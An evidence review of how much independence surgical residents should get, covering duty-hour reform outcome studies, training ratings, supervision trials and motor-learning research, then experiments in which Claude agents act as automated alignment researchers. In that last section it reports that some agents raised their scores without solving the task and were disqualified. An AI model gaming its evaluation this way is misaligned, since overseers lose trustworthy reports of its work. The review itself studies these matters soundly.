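If modern training produces less capable surgeons, their patients should do worse than the patients of earlier graduates did at the same stage. The largest study to test this found no rise in deaths among new surgeons' patients, but the operations took longer.

### New surgeons before and after 2003

*Duty Hour Reform and the Outcomes of Patients Treated by New Surgeons* (Kelz, Niknam and colleagues, 2020) used Medicare records of 1,483,074 patients who had general or orthopaedic operations in hospital. The study included 2,762 new surgeons who finished residency before the 80-hour limit on the working week and operated between 1999 and 2003, and 2,119 who trained after the limit began and operated between 2009 and 2013. Surgeons counted as new for their first three years of independent billing after residency.

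Surgery became safer for everyone over that decade, so comparing the two groups directly would favour the later one. Kelz and colleagues instead paired each new surgeon with one at the same hospital who had practised for at least ten years. They randomly chose ten of each new surgeon's patients and matched them to ten of the experienced surgeon's patients who had the same operations in the same period. The matched patients were also similar in age, sex, other illnesses and whether they came in as emergencies.

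| Period | Deaths within 30 days, new surgeons | Deaths within 30 days, experienced surgeons | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2003 | 7.0% | 6.3% | 1.13 (1.05–1.22) |
| 2009–2013 | 6.2% | 5.9% | 1.06 (0.97–1.16) |

Each odds ratio measures the disadvantage of having a new surgeon in that period. A difference-in-differences comparison tests whether that disadvantage grew. Better drugs or intensive care at a hospital should help both surgeons' patients, so their effects should largely cancel out. The change is the later odds ratio divided by the earlier one, which Kelz and colleagues put at 0.93, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.05.

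The new surgeons' disadvantage seems to have shrunk by about 7%, although this could be due to chance. At the upper end of the interval, the disadvantage would have grown by 5%, or roughly three extra deaths per 1,000 patients, so a large increase in deaths is unlikely.

In general surgery alone, the change was more favourable to the later graduates, at 0.86 (0.74 to 1.00), but fell just short of statistical significance. The later graduates also did better relative to experienced surgeons on readmission or death after discharge, but only because the experienced surgeons' rate rose slightly.

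The method works only if the experienced surgeons are a steady benchmark. Those operating in 2009–2013 had practised for at least ten years, so they too had trained before the reform. A smaller concern is that 14% of new surgeons in the later group were excluded because they had no suitable match, about twice the share in the earlier group.

### Slower operations and longer stays

Other results did get worse from the earlier graduates to the later ones. Relative to experienced surgeons' patients, the graduates' patients saw their time under anaesthesia rise by nine minutes (interval 8 to 10), their odds of an unusually long hospital stay by 8%, and their cost by $255, though the interval for cost ran from $2 to $508.

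Long hospital stays became less common for patients of both new and experienced surgeons, but the drop was larger for experienced surgeons. Kelz and colleagues suggest that younger surgeons, whose training put more emphasis on hospitals as systems, may keep patients in longer to avoid readmissions. That would not explain the extra time under anaesthesia, which is the study's best evidence that later graduates operated less fluently. The extra time also fits fellowship directors' complaints better than the death rates do.

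### What changed between the two groups

The study compares two periods of training, but nobody measured how much autonomy each surgeon received. Autonomy may also have differed only modestly between the periods. Many of the earlier graduates were residents in the late 1990s, when Medicare's billing rule and the audits were already bringing attendings back into the operating room. The later graduates trained while residents' independence was falling in Veterans Affairs hospitals, but it would fall further, and the last of them had entered practice by 2013. The study therefore does not include surgeons who spent their whole residency at the lower level of autonomy that followed.

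Other changes in training, most obviously fellowships, could have made up for lost autonomy. Kelz and colleagues deliberately ignored fellowships, so a surgeon who left residency unready and improved during one would appear in the data only after improving. They point out that most new surgeons do a broad range of operations, many of which they learned only as residents. But a year of supervised cancer surgery probably makes someone better at ordinary bowel surgery too.

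Surgeons who have done a fellowship seem to start well. Tsilimigras, Chatzipanagiotou and colleagues (2024), in *Practice Patterns and Outcomes Among Surgical Oncology Fellowship Graduates*, examined 11,746 complex cancer operations by 676 surgeons. The companion article, *ASO Author Reflections*, gives adjusted rates of serious complications of 13.0% for early-career surgeons and 12.8% for late-career surgeons. Deaths within 90 days were 7.2% and 6.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But "early" meant the first seven years, so results from a poor first year could be averaged out by later ones. The study also had no comparison group of surgeons without a fellowship, so the fellowship may not be the reason for the results.

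Death within 30 days is a crude measure of surgical skill. More than nine in ten patients in every group survived, no doubt including some whose operations went badly. A good hospital team can also save a patient after a surgeon's mistake, and Kelz and colleagues found that patients who developed complications were almost as likely to survive under new surgeons as under experienced ones.

The sample also included only people over 65 who stayed in hospital. Most hernia repairs are day surgery, so the study largely missed the operation that residents in Veterans Affairs hospitals most often did without a scrubbed attending.

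### Harder patients and less experience

The same research group looked more closely at the later period in *A National Comparison of Operative Outcomes of New and Experienced Surgeons* (2021). They matched the patients in stages to see how much of the gap in deaths came from the patients and how much from the surgeons. The death rate among new surgeons' patients was 6.2% at every stage.

| Patients matched on | Deaths, experienced surgeons | Odds ratio for new surgeons |
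|---|---|---|
| Year of operation | 4.5% | 1.42 |
| Year and type of operation | 5.1% | 1.24 |
| The above and emergency admission | 5.6% | 1.12 |
| The above and the patient's health | 5.9% | 1.06 |

Most of the gap came from the types of cases new surgeons take. Emergencies made up 54% of their cases, compared with 26% for their experienced colleagues. Knee replacements, which are usually planned, made up 17% of new surgeons' cases and 48% of their experienced colleagues' cases, according to a summary with the same title by Penn LDI (2019), a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

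New surgeons therefore tend to get harder cases than the ones they handled alone as residents. Attendings probably let residents operate alone on the patients they expect to do well, but a few months after graduating, those residents may be taking the emergencies while established colleagues do the planned work. A resident who has operated alone only on easy cases is poorly prepared for that. Penn LDI suggests encouraging new surgeons to discuss high-risk cases with an experienced colleague, which would restore some supervision when it may be most useful.

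Inexperience probably still does some harm. Among 1.3 million Medicare operations of 26 core types between 2007 and 2019, the adjusted death rate was 5.5% for surgeons in their first year of practice and 4.7% for those in their fifteenth. These figures cover the first year alone, whereas Kelz and colleagues grouped it with the next two. But new surgeons also did worse than experienced ones in 1999–2003, so such a gap isn't evidence that training has declined.

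In *Evaluating Educational Outcomes Using Patient Outcomes of New Surgeons Performing Partial Colectomy*, George, Thelen and colleagues (2023) made a more telling comparison between partial bowel removal, for which they considered residents' training limited, and gallbladder removal, for which they considered it robust. They used Medicare claims from 2007 to 2018 for about 340,000 bowel and 356,000 gallbladder operations.

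| Operation and outcome within 30 days | Surgeon's first year | Surgeon's fifteenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Partial bowel removal: serious complications | 5.22% | 4.37% |
| Partial bowel removal: death | 3.05% | 2.83% |
| Gallbladder removal: serious complications | 4.11% | 3.89% |
| Gallbladder removal: death | 1.71% | 1.70% |

For every 1,000 bowel operations, first-year surgeons had about eight or nine more patients with serious complications and two more deaths. Both differences were statistically significant, but neither was for gallbladder surgery. This is what one would expect if gaps in residency later harmed patients. It also agrees with the ratings by attendings, who judged fewer graduating residents ready for bowel removal than for common operations.

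However, bowel removal is also the harder operation, so surgeons might need several years of practice to master it however well they had trained. Comparing first-year surgeons from different decades would help separate the two explanations, but George and colleagues' data begin after the reform.

### Whether training ratings predict complications

If attendings can recognise residents who are not ready, low ratings in training should predict complications later. Since 2013 the ACGME has required programmes to report ratings called Milestones, which cover knowledge, technical skill, communication and professional conduct. On the five-point version used in vascular surgery, level 4 means the resident is ready to practise unsupervised.

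*Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings* (Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2024) linked the ratings that 327 vascular surgeons received six months before graduating to 4,213 operations they later did in practice. In each operation, the surgeon repaired a bulging abdominal aorta from inside the vessel. Major complications, ranging from kidney failure to death, followed 9.5% of the operations.

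The ratings predicted major complications only for graduates of programmes that gave low ratings on average. Among graduates of programmes averaging 3.50, a surgeon rated one point higher than another had half the odds of a major complication (odds ratio 0.50, interval 0.26 to 0.95). The odds ratio was 0.68 for programmes averaging 3.75, 0.92 for those at 4.00 and 1.24 for those at 4.25, none of them statistically significant. Smith and colleagues suggest that stricter programmes may use the whole scale, which would make their low ratings more informative.

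This evidence is encouraging but limited. More than three-quarters of programmes averaged above 3.75, so the clear result applies to a minority of them. A full point is also a very large difference between two residents at one programme. For a more typical difference of a third of a point, the same result implies odds about 20% lower. Half the surgeons had eight operations or fewer in the data, too few to judge them individually. In addition, 60% of eligible graduates worked at hospitals outside the registry.

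Kendrick and colleagues found no association between general surgery residents' ratings and later complications or deaths among their patients (described in Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025, *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*). They followed 701 residents into their first two years of practice, covering 12,400 higher-risk operations. Complications occurred in 23% of operations by surgeons who had been rated proficient and 22% of those by surgeons rated not yet proficient. Rates of severe complications (9%) and death (5%) were the same in both groups. Ratings of technical skill did not predict outcomes any better.

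None of Kendrick's surgeons had done a fellowship, so further training cannot have erased the differences between them. The ratings may have been poor measures of operating ability. Smith's team used only the 15 of 31 vascular ratings that experts considered relevant to the aortic repair. They also had complication records designed for that procedure, while Kendrick's team relied on insurance claims. Smith's team compared each resident with others from the same programme, which reduces the effect of generous or harsh raters.

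The timing of the ratings may matter too. *The Predictive Performance of General Surgery Milestones on Post-Graduation Outcomes* (2024) applied machine learning to 120 features of the ratings that 278 general surgeons had received as residents. The most predictive features came from ratings made 12 to 18 months before graduation. By the final assessment, residents' scores were too similar to distinguish them well, possibly because programmes are reluctant to mark down someone who is about to leave. With 120 features and only 278 surgeons, some apparent predictors could be due to chance, so the result needs confirming in other graduates.

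Chen and colleagues found clearer results for communication in a study of 1,349 new doctors in family medicine, internal medicine and obstetrics. Doctors rated higher for communication in training received the top overall score from 83.2% of their patients, compared with 79.7% for those rated lower. Attendings' ratings can therefore predict some aspects of later practice, but communication is easier to observe than the ability to operate without help.

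### Graduates of different programmes

The strongest sign that where doctors train matters comes from obstetrics. *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors* (Asch, 2009) describes a study of 4.9 million deliveries in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007, by 4,124 obstetricians from 107 residency programmes. The researchers ranked the programmes by how often their graduates' patients had major complications. After adjustment, the complication rate was 10.3% for graduates of the top fifth of programmes and 13.6% for those of the bottom fifth.

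That is one extra complication for every 30 women, a much larger difference than Kelz and colleagues found between eras. The ranking exaggerates the difference somewhat, because programmes whose graduates had bad luck would also fall into the bottom fifth. But programmes that did badly on one complication tended to do badly on others, so luck probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

Good programmes may also attract able doctors and add little to their skill. The researchers tested this by adjusting for scores on the medical licensing examinations, which doctors typically take around the start of residency. The ranking of programmes hardly changed. Either the programmes taught their residents different amounts, or the examinations did not measure the abilities that matter at a delivery. Patients choosing an obstetrician do not need to know which explanation is right, as Asch points out,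 but people trying to improve training do.

General surgery programmes also differ in how their graduates perform. *Using patient outcomes to assess surgical residency program performance* (Mathias, 2015) reports that patients of surgeons from the top third of programmes were significantly less likely to have adverse events. Neither study measured how much independence the programmes gave residents. The better programmes might have allowed more autonomy, supervised more closely or had busier operating rooms.

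### Board examinations

Lazar and colleagues write that the ACGME relies heavily on the share of graduates who pass their board examinations at the first attempt. For a while this measure seemed to confirm a decline, as the pass rate on the oral certifying examination fell by 7% between 2006 and 2010, according to *The American Board of Surgery Certifying Examination* (2012).

However, the rate had already dropped significantly between 2006 and 2007, when most candidates had started residency before the 80-hour week. Shorter hours can therefore explain only part of the decline. More recent first-time pass rates on the written examination were high, at 95% to 97% from 2019 to 2022, according to board figures reproduced by the exam-preparation company TrueLearn in *ABS Qualifying Exam*. These figures do not show that the oral results recovered, because the two examinations test different things.

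In Kelz and colleagues' data, the share of new general surgeons' patients whose surgeon was board-certified also appeared to fall, from 86.7% in the earlier period to 76.1% in the later one. The researchers checked certification at the end of each period, so surgeons who passed their examinations after that would have counted as uncertified. Relative death rates did not rise between the two periods.

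Examination results are a poor measure of what autonomy might teach, because a candidate can explain how to obtain the critical view of safety without ever having obtained it unaided. *Analysis of Surgeon and Program Characteristics Associated with Success* (Barry, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on the earlier licensing examinations strongly predicted who would pass the surgical boards between 2007 and 2019, but the size and type of the residency programme did not. The American Board of Surgery's *For Residency & Fellowship Programs* describes pass rates as only one factor that may be relevant in evaluating a programme.

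### The missing study of individual surgeons

No published study appears to have linked individual surgeons' autonomy as residents to the outcomes of the patients they later treated. Smith and Kendrick followed individuals but used general ratings of competence. Asch's team compared programmes without measuring autonomy, and Kelz's team compared eras. In 2026, *Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes*, by Kumar's team at Royal Papworth, still listed following residents through their training as future work.

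Much of the necessary data exists. Smith and colleagues showed that researchers can link training records to later operations through each American doctor's identification number. The board had collected more than 525,000 entrustment assessments by October 2025, according to the *2025 ABS Update* (2025) from SAGES, a society of keyhole and digestive surgeons. However, these assessments record how much supervision a resident needs, which may differ from how much the attending gave. Ratings on the Zwisch scale would be a closer measure of the supervision given.

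Attendings give more capable residents more independence, so the fairest comparison would again be between permissive and cautious programmes. If 5.0% of patients had serious complications when their surgeon trained at a permissive programme, and 5.5% when the surgeon trained at a cautious one, a study would need about 31,000 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if some surgeons are much better than others. The later cohort of new general surgeons in Kelz's data averaged 28 Medicare operations each, so the study would need about 1,100 new surgeons per group. That is feasible with several years of national records, but far beyond a single hospital.

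## Trials and learning experiments on closer supervision

Attendings choose which cases residents do unsupervised, and this distorts most comparisons of supervised and unsupervised residents. Researchers can avoid the problem by assigning the level of supervision at random, but they have rarely done so with real patients. No published trial appears to have randomised surgical residents to more or less independence. Existing experiments changed supervision on medical wards, changed surgeons' working hours, or tested how guidance affects learning in simpler tasks.

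### Attendings on ward rounds

*Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* (Finn, Metlay and colleagues, 2018) tested closer supervision on the general medical wards of a large academic hospital. Residents there reviewed their patients together on a round each morning and planned the day's care. Under standard supervision, the attending joined them only for newly admitted patients and discussed the others with them later in the day. Under increased supervision, the attending stayed for the whole round.

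The trial lasted nine months and covered 1,259 patients. Each of the 22 attendings worked under both arrangements, so an unusually careful or relaxed attending affected both sides of the comparison. The order was random, so attendings could not choose to stay away only when the patients looked easy.

| Measure | Standard supervision | Attending on the whole round |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 | 91.1 |
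| Time interns spent speaking | 64 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Interns who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
| Interns who felt efficient | 73% | 55% |
| More senior residents who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |
| Attendings who rated the quality of care favourably | 80% | 100% |

The error rate was about 15% lower when the attending joined the whole round, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Judging by the confidence intervals for the two rates, the true effect could be anything from about 35% fewer errors to 11% more. The trial was too small to rule out a cut of a third in medical errors, which would easily justify the attending's time. Ciarkowski, a hospital physician who summarised the trial for colleagues, therefore went too far in concluding that the attending's presence "does not improve patient safety".

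The effects on residents were clearer. Discussion of the established patients took 202 minutes on average under both arrangements, but interns (first-year residents) spoke for nine minutes less when the attending was there. The more senior residents reported the largest loss of autonomy, perhaps because they run the round when no attending is present. Only 19 of their survey responses came from rounds with an attending and 31 from rounds without one, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

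Finn and colleagues measured residents' speaking time and feeling of autonomy but did not test what they could do afterwards, so the extra nine minutes may have made them better doctors or may have made no difference. Ciarkowski also points out that the hospital's residency programme already emphasised autonomy. Residents elsewhere might have needed the attending more.

Like most observational studies of operations without a scrubbed attending, the trial found no clear harm from looser supervision. But an attending can often still reverse a poor ward decision after hearing about it that afternoon, which isn't possible with a surgical injury such as a cut bile duct.

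### Flexible working hours in surgery

The largest randomised trial in surgical training, the FIRST trial (Flexibility in Duty Hour Requirements for Surgical Trainees; Bilimoria et al., 2016), tested a change to residents' hours. It randomly assigned 117 American general surgery programmes to one of two sets of rules for a year. One group followed the existing national limits. The other kept the 80-hour week but could ignore the limits on shift length and the minimum time off between shifts.

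Among 138,691 patients, 9.1% died or had a serious complication within 30 days under the flexible-hours rules, compared with 9.0% under the standard ones. Residents in the two groups were about equally likely to be dissatisfied with their education (11.0% and 10.7%). Those on flexible hours were less likely to report leaving during an operation (7.0% against 13.2%) or handing over a patient with an unresolved problem (32.0% against 46.3%).

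These results are weak evidence about independence, because both groups had the same supervision rules. A resident who stays to the end of a long bowel operation sees how it turns out, but may spend all of it holding a retractor while the attending operates. More time together could lead the attending to trust the resident with more of the next operation, but the trial did not measure this.

Patient outcomes are also a poor measure of what residents learned. Attendings were responsible for these operations and probably scrubbed in for most of them, so the results depended heavily on the attendings' skill. Any benefit or harm to the residents' ability would appear mainly after graduation.

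### Why frequent guidance might weaken learning

The best-known explanation for why supervision might slow residents' learning is the guidance hypothesis, which comes from research on simple movements. Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed it in a 1984 review of experiments on feedback, meaning information about how far each attempt missed its target.

In experiments on motor skills, more feedback reliably improved performance during practice. However, Schmidt and Shapiro (1988) explain in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* that nearly all of these experiments measured only that. In the few that tested people again later without feedback, those who had received less of it tended to be more accurate. Two of these early experiments had an obvious flaw because they gave everyone feedback ten times, so people who received it on one attempt in ten practised ten times as much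 as those who received it on every attempt.

Winstein and Schmidt (1990) had two groups learn an arm movement with the same amount of practice. One group received feedback after every attempt. The other received it every time at first and then less and less often, for half of its attempts overall. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, report that the two groups performed about equally well during practice, but the group with less feedback did better when tested afterwards. The gap was wider after two days than after ten minutes. The group with less feedback did better even on a test with feedback after every attempt, which was how the other group had practised.

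Delaying feedback had a similar effect in a 1989 experiment. People who saw a graph of their errors only after every 15 attempts were the least accurate during practice and the most accurate two days later, when they had no feedback. People who learned their error after each attempt showed the reverse pattern.

The usual explanation is that learners rely on the feedback and do not learn to notice their own errors. Something similar could happen in an operation. If the attending says "not there" before every wrong cut, the resident's dissection will look good, but the resident may never learn why those spots were dangerous.

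Schmidt and Bjork add that teachers may not realise this is happening, because they watch their trainees practise but seldom see them perform months later. Learners can also misjudge their practice, as in a study where people learning to type learned least from the schedule they liked best. So neither an attending's rating at the end of an operation nor a resident's satisfaction reliably shows how much help is best.

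The evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than these experiments suggest. In the first experiment in Schmidt and Shapiro's own project, 48 students learned to move a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly 550 milliseconds. Two days later, students who had received feedback on a third of their 102 attempts did not do significantly better than those who had received it on every attempt. Schmidt and Shapiro still thought that their experiments as a whole supported the hypothesis.

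*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* combined 37 studies with 1,145 participants. Less frequent feedback improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations on tests about a day later and by 0.06 on immediate tests. The 0.21 advantage is small, placing the average learner with less feedback above about 58% of learners with full feedback. The difference between the two results could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47), so the studies do not confirm that the benefit emerges with time. Only half of the 74 eligible articles could be included, because many lacked the necessary data.

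### Trying a problem before the lesson

A second reason to withhold help is that people may learn more from an explanation after trying the problem themselves. Manu Kapur, a learning scientist, calls this "productive failure". In his classroom experiments, one group of ninth-grade students saw how many goals several footballers had scored each year and had to invent a way to measure who was the most consistent. They had not yet learned about standard deviation, and most of their methods were inadequate. Their teacher then compared their methods with the correct one. Another group had the lesson first and solved problems afterwards. Both groups later calculated standard deviations about equally well, but the students who had tried first understood the idea better and applied it better to new problems.

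Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, combined 166 such comparisons from 53 studies. Students who tried the problem first scored an average of 0.36 standard deviations higher, which means the average student in that group would outscore about 64% of those taught first. Kapur invented the method, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but many of the studies came from other researchers.

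The benefit depends on who is learning and what they are learning. Tech & Learning's *Study* reports that second to fifth graders did not share the older students' advantage, and that instruction first worked just as well for teaching a procedure. If the same applies in surgery, residents would gain nothing from working out for themselves how to tie a knot, but they might gain from deciding whether they can see a gallbladder's duct and artery clearly enough to start clipping before they hear what the attending thinks.

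*Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021) describes a university course in Zurich where students could attempt exercises on new material before five of each semester's lectures. It reports that about 60% of students did so, and that their pass rate was 20% higher than the usual 55%. But students chose whether to do the exercises, and the keenest ones presumably did, so the comparison has the same weakness as studies in which attendings choose which residents to trust.

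### Encouraging mistakes

Some trainers go further and tell learners to expect mistakes and explore them. In an experiment by Keith and Frese (2005), 55 students learned a computer program. Some followed instructions designed to prevent errors. The others had much less guidance and were told that errors were a useful part of learning. This second group did better on later tasks. Recordings of them thinking aloud suggested that this was because they planned and checked their own work more and controlled their frustration better.

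Keith and Frese's 2008 meta-analysis covered 24 studies with 2,183 participants. Error training beat other training methods by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. The advantage was larger, at 0.80, for tasks that differed in structure from those in the training. New surgeons also face unfamiliar problems, especially in emergencies.

During an operation, an attending can let a resident make a harmless mistake, such as choosing an awkward angle for an instrument, and wait to see whether the resident corrects it. Mistakes that could injure a patient belong on a simulator. The studies combined freedom to explore with encouragement to make errors. Keith and Frese found that both helped, so a resident who works alone but is afraid of making mistakes may get only part of the benefit.

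### Guidance on surgical simulators

Experiments with surgical tasks have given mixed results. Xeroulis and colleagues (2007) taught 60 medical students to stitch and tie knots. An expert advised one group during practice attempts and another only after them. A third group used a teaching video on a computer, and a fourth practised with no further help. By the end of the session, the first three groups were better than the fourth. A month later, the group advised during attempts no longer had a clear advantage over the fourth, but the other two groups still did.

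This result fits the guidance hypothesis, and the study tested a real surgical skill after a long delay. The expert was available to both coached groups, so they differed in when they received advice, not in whether anyone was watching. But the evidence comes from comparing each coached group with the unaided students, which is weaker than a clear difference between the two coached groups would have been, and knot-tying is one of the first skills a surgeon learns.

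The results of a more recent trial leaned the other way. In *Does supervision matter?*, Gkekas, Edblom and colleagues (2026) randomised 20 medical students in Sweden who had never done keyhole surgery. The students had 20 minutes to practise passing a thread through eight loops with keyhole instruments. An instructor guided eight students throughout over a video link, and the other twelve practised alone. All 20 then did the task three times without help.

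On the first test, the guided students took an average of 168 seconds and the students who had practised alone took 213. The 45-second difference was not statistically significant, and the interval ran from the guided students being 108 seconds faster to 18 seconds slower. By the third test the gap in average times had grown to 56 seconds, although Gkekas and colleagues write that the trend had disappeared. The gap was less significant only because the times of the students who had practised alone varied so much.

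The trial was too small to support firm conclusions, because Gkekas and colleagues struggled to recruit the 40 students they had planned for. A fault also erased the simulator's records of errors and instrument movements, so they could compare only speed. Most importantly, the students took the tests right after practice, when the guidance hypothesis predicts little or no disadvantage from having had help. A test a week later would have been far more informative.

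The students' opinions changed more than their speed did. Those who practised alone rated the value of feedback at 4.6 out of 5 beforehand, but rated the simulator's feedback only 2.6 afterwards. Guided students found the training easier than they had expected. Gkekas and colleagues recommend close supervision at the start, followed by plenty of independent practice. That is sensible advice, but their trial did not test it, because no group trained with guidance first and then practised alone.

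Researchers could also use simulators to vary supervision in emergencies without endangering anyone. Piquette, Mylopoulos and LeBlanc (2012), in *Effects of levels of clinical supervision during simulated ICU scenarios*, randomly assigned 54 intensive-care residents to treat a simulated patient with a supervisor beside them, immediately available or further away. Surgical educators could use the same design with a simulated bleeding artery, then test every resident alone a month later.

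### The case for direct instruction

Leaving beginners to work things out can waste their time. Klahr and Nigam (2004) studied 112 third and fourth graders who were using balls and ramps to learn how to design a fair experiment, in which only one thing changes at a time. Of the children whose teacher explained and demonstrated this, 77% mastered it, compared with 23% of those left to explore the same equipment.

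The children who had discovered the rule for themselves were also no better than the others at judging the flaws in someone else's science project. This counts against the idea that people understand something more deeply when they discover it themselves. However, the exploring group never received the lesson, whereas students in productive-failure experiments are taught after their attempt. The two sets of results are compatible if struggling is useful mainly as preparation for an explanation.

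According to cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed, beginners struggle because people can keep only a few new things in mind at once. A first-year resident who is trying to control two instruments, interpret a flat image of a three-dimensional space and remember the next step has little attention left for learning from the result. If an attending takes over some of that work, the rest is easier to learn.

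Feedback also seems to help more when a movement is complicated. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, 27 people practised on a ski simulator for two days and took a test without feedback on the third. Those who had received feedback on every attempt did best, followed by those who had received it on half of their attempts, then those who had received none. The experiment was small, but a ski simulator has more in common with keyhole surgery than a slide on a track does. Guadagnoli and Lee (2004) suggested that the best amount of feedback depends on how hard the task is for the person learning it, so a junior resident might need frequent advice during an operation and a chief resident very little during the same one.

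### When to give independence

Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues (2001) observed this change in the same learners. They taught trade apprentices to write programs for industrial control circuits. At first, the apprentices learned more from studying worked-out solutions, but after further training they learned more from solving problems themselves.

For surgery, this favours close guidance when a resident is new to an operation and much less once the resident can usually complete it. The right time to reduce guidance depends on the operation as much as on the year of training, because a fourth-year resident may be experienced at hernia repair but a beginner at thyroid removal. Residents whom attendings rate as practice-ready but still help probably have the most to gain from independence.

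The experiments also suggest that the timing of advice matters more than the attending's absence. Almost all of them varied when, how often, or in what form learners received help, while an instructor or experimenter remained in charge. An attending could similarly stay in the room, ask what the resident plans to do, keep quiet unless the patient is at risk, and go through the mistakes afterwards. This should reduce patient safety much less than leaving the resident alone would. But it may not teach some things that only real responsibility does, such as deciding when to call for help, because a resident who knows that the attending will speak up before any serious error can treat the attending's silence as approval.

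Most of these tasks took minutes or hours to learn, and mistakes harmed nobody. Residents train for five years, and an operation provides some feedback even when the attending is silent, since a torn vessel bleeds. A resident with a silent attending therefore gets more feedback than a student guessing at the speed of a slide, and may learn more from working without comments. But a student who guesses wrong can try again, and the resident and patient can't count on a second attempt.

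## Experiments with more and less human direction of AI researchers

Developers can test the effects of close supervision more directly on AI researchers than surgeons can on residents, because they can run copies of one system on the same problem and change only how much people direct it. People can direct a system by choosing the problem, telling it how to work on the problem, or checking the results. The experiments so far suggest that detailed instructions about method often add little and can make results worse, but that choosing the problem and checking the results still matter a great deal. These experiments measure the research produced, not whether the systems improve by working alone.

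### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published one of these experiments, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on "weak-to-strong supervision", the problem of training a capable model with labels from a less capable one that gets many of them wrong. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

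In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Wen and colleagues measured success by the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak model picks the right reply 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. If a new method gets the strong model to 75% using only the weak model's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between them, a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak model, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

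Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents then received the code for those methods. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to begin, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. An agent proposed an idea, trained the strong model, sent the model's answers to a separate server and got back a score. The agents shared findings and code, and each decided what to try next. After five more days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000, their best method scored 0.97. In the example above, 0.23 would mean 64.6% right and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

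The comparison overstates the agents' advantage. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 110 hours, and these two were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Nobody directed the agents step by step in the main experiment, so the difference between 0.23 and 0.97 does not measure how much worse they would have done under close direction.

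### Vague directions and prescribed steps

Wen and colleagues also ran a second team of nine agents without the varied suggestions, which gives a better idea of the effect of direction. These agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress. Even so, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the experiment, puts their final score at almost triple the human one, which would be a little under 0.69. Giving each agent a vague suggestion therefore seems to have raised the score by about 0.3, though with only one team in each condition, some of the difference could be chance.

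More detailed direction had the opposite effect. While building the system, Wen's team had the agents follow a fixed sequence: propose ideas, plan, write the code, run a quick test, train the model in full, analyse the results and start again. The agents did worse than with no sequence. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, agents following the sequence rushed into full training, while agents without it first ran a small experiment to test the assumption.

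The team also tried giving the agents a pool of specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance. This worked much worse than giving them vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice, and the agents kept using computing time on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have moved on.

These findings are the most directly relevant to the drawbacks of close direction, but the evidence for them is thin. They come from development runs that Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale and for which they report no scores. The specific ideas also came from an AI model, so their failure is weak evidence about how well an expert's instructions would work.

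The agents' methods were less useful outside the experiment that produced the 0.97 score. On tasks the agents had not worked on, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, and it produced a gain of half a point, which could easily be noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78 in the main experiment, so the best method may never have been tested at full scale. Some agents also raised their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

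### Human ideas as starting points

A second Anthropic study, from August 2026, tested human direction with many more runs. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinions) and obeying disguised harmful requests. The agents worked on one behaviour at a time and tried to close the gap between the original model's test scores and perfect scores.

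The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of these behaviours. They started 30 runs, each from one human idea. The agents had to carry out the idea faithfully before trying to improve it, but they could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. In 30 other runs on the same problems, the agents chose their own direction. The two sets of runs reached similar scores.

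A smaller experiment on disguised harmful requests compared teams with no human idea, teams sharing one idea, and teams whose agents each had a different idea, with seven runs of each. The teams without human ideas did slightly better, but the differences were within the margin of error. Giving agents different ideas made their early attempts more varied, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. In the April experiment, varied starting points had seemed to help a lot. The August study used a newer model, a different problem and more teams, so the earlier benefit may have been specific to the April experiment or partly luck.

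Experts' ideas therefore neither helped nor hurt much, but the experts directed the agents only loosely. An agent that can drop a bad idea after a fair trial loses little by starting with it. All the agents also began by reading a survey of published research, which may have given them much of what the experts knew. For this reason, Chen and colleagues caution that the experiment does not test whether human ideas help in general.

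Firm restrictions on method had a much larger effect. In extra runs on sycophancy, the researchers limited the kinds of training that the agents could use:

| Training methods allowed | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Any | 26.4% |
| Imitating example answers, or matching the outputs of a version of the same model | 18.7% |
| Imitating example answers copied from public data | 6.0% |
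| Imitating example answers from any permitted source | 4.5% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers set the limits only to find out which methods mattered. Still, a supervisor convinced that better examples were the answer would have held these agents to less than a quarter of what they could achieve.

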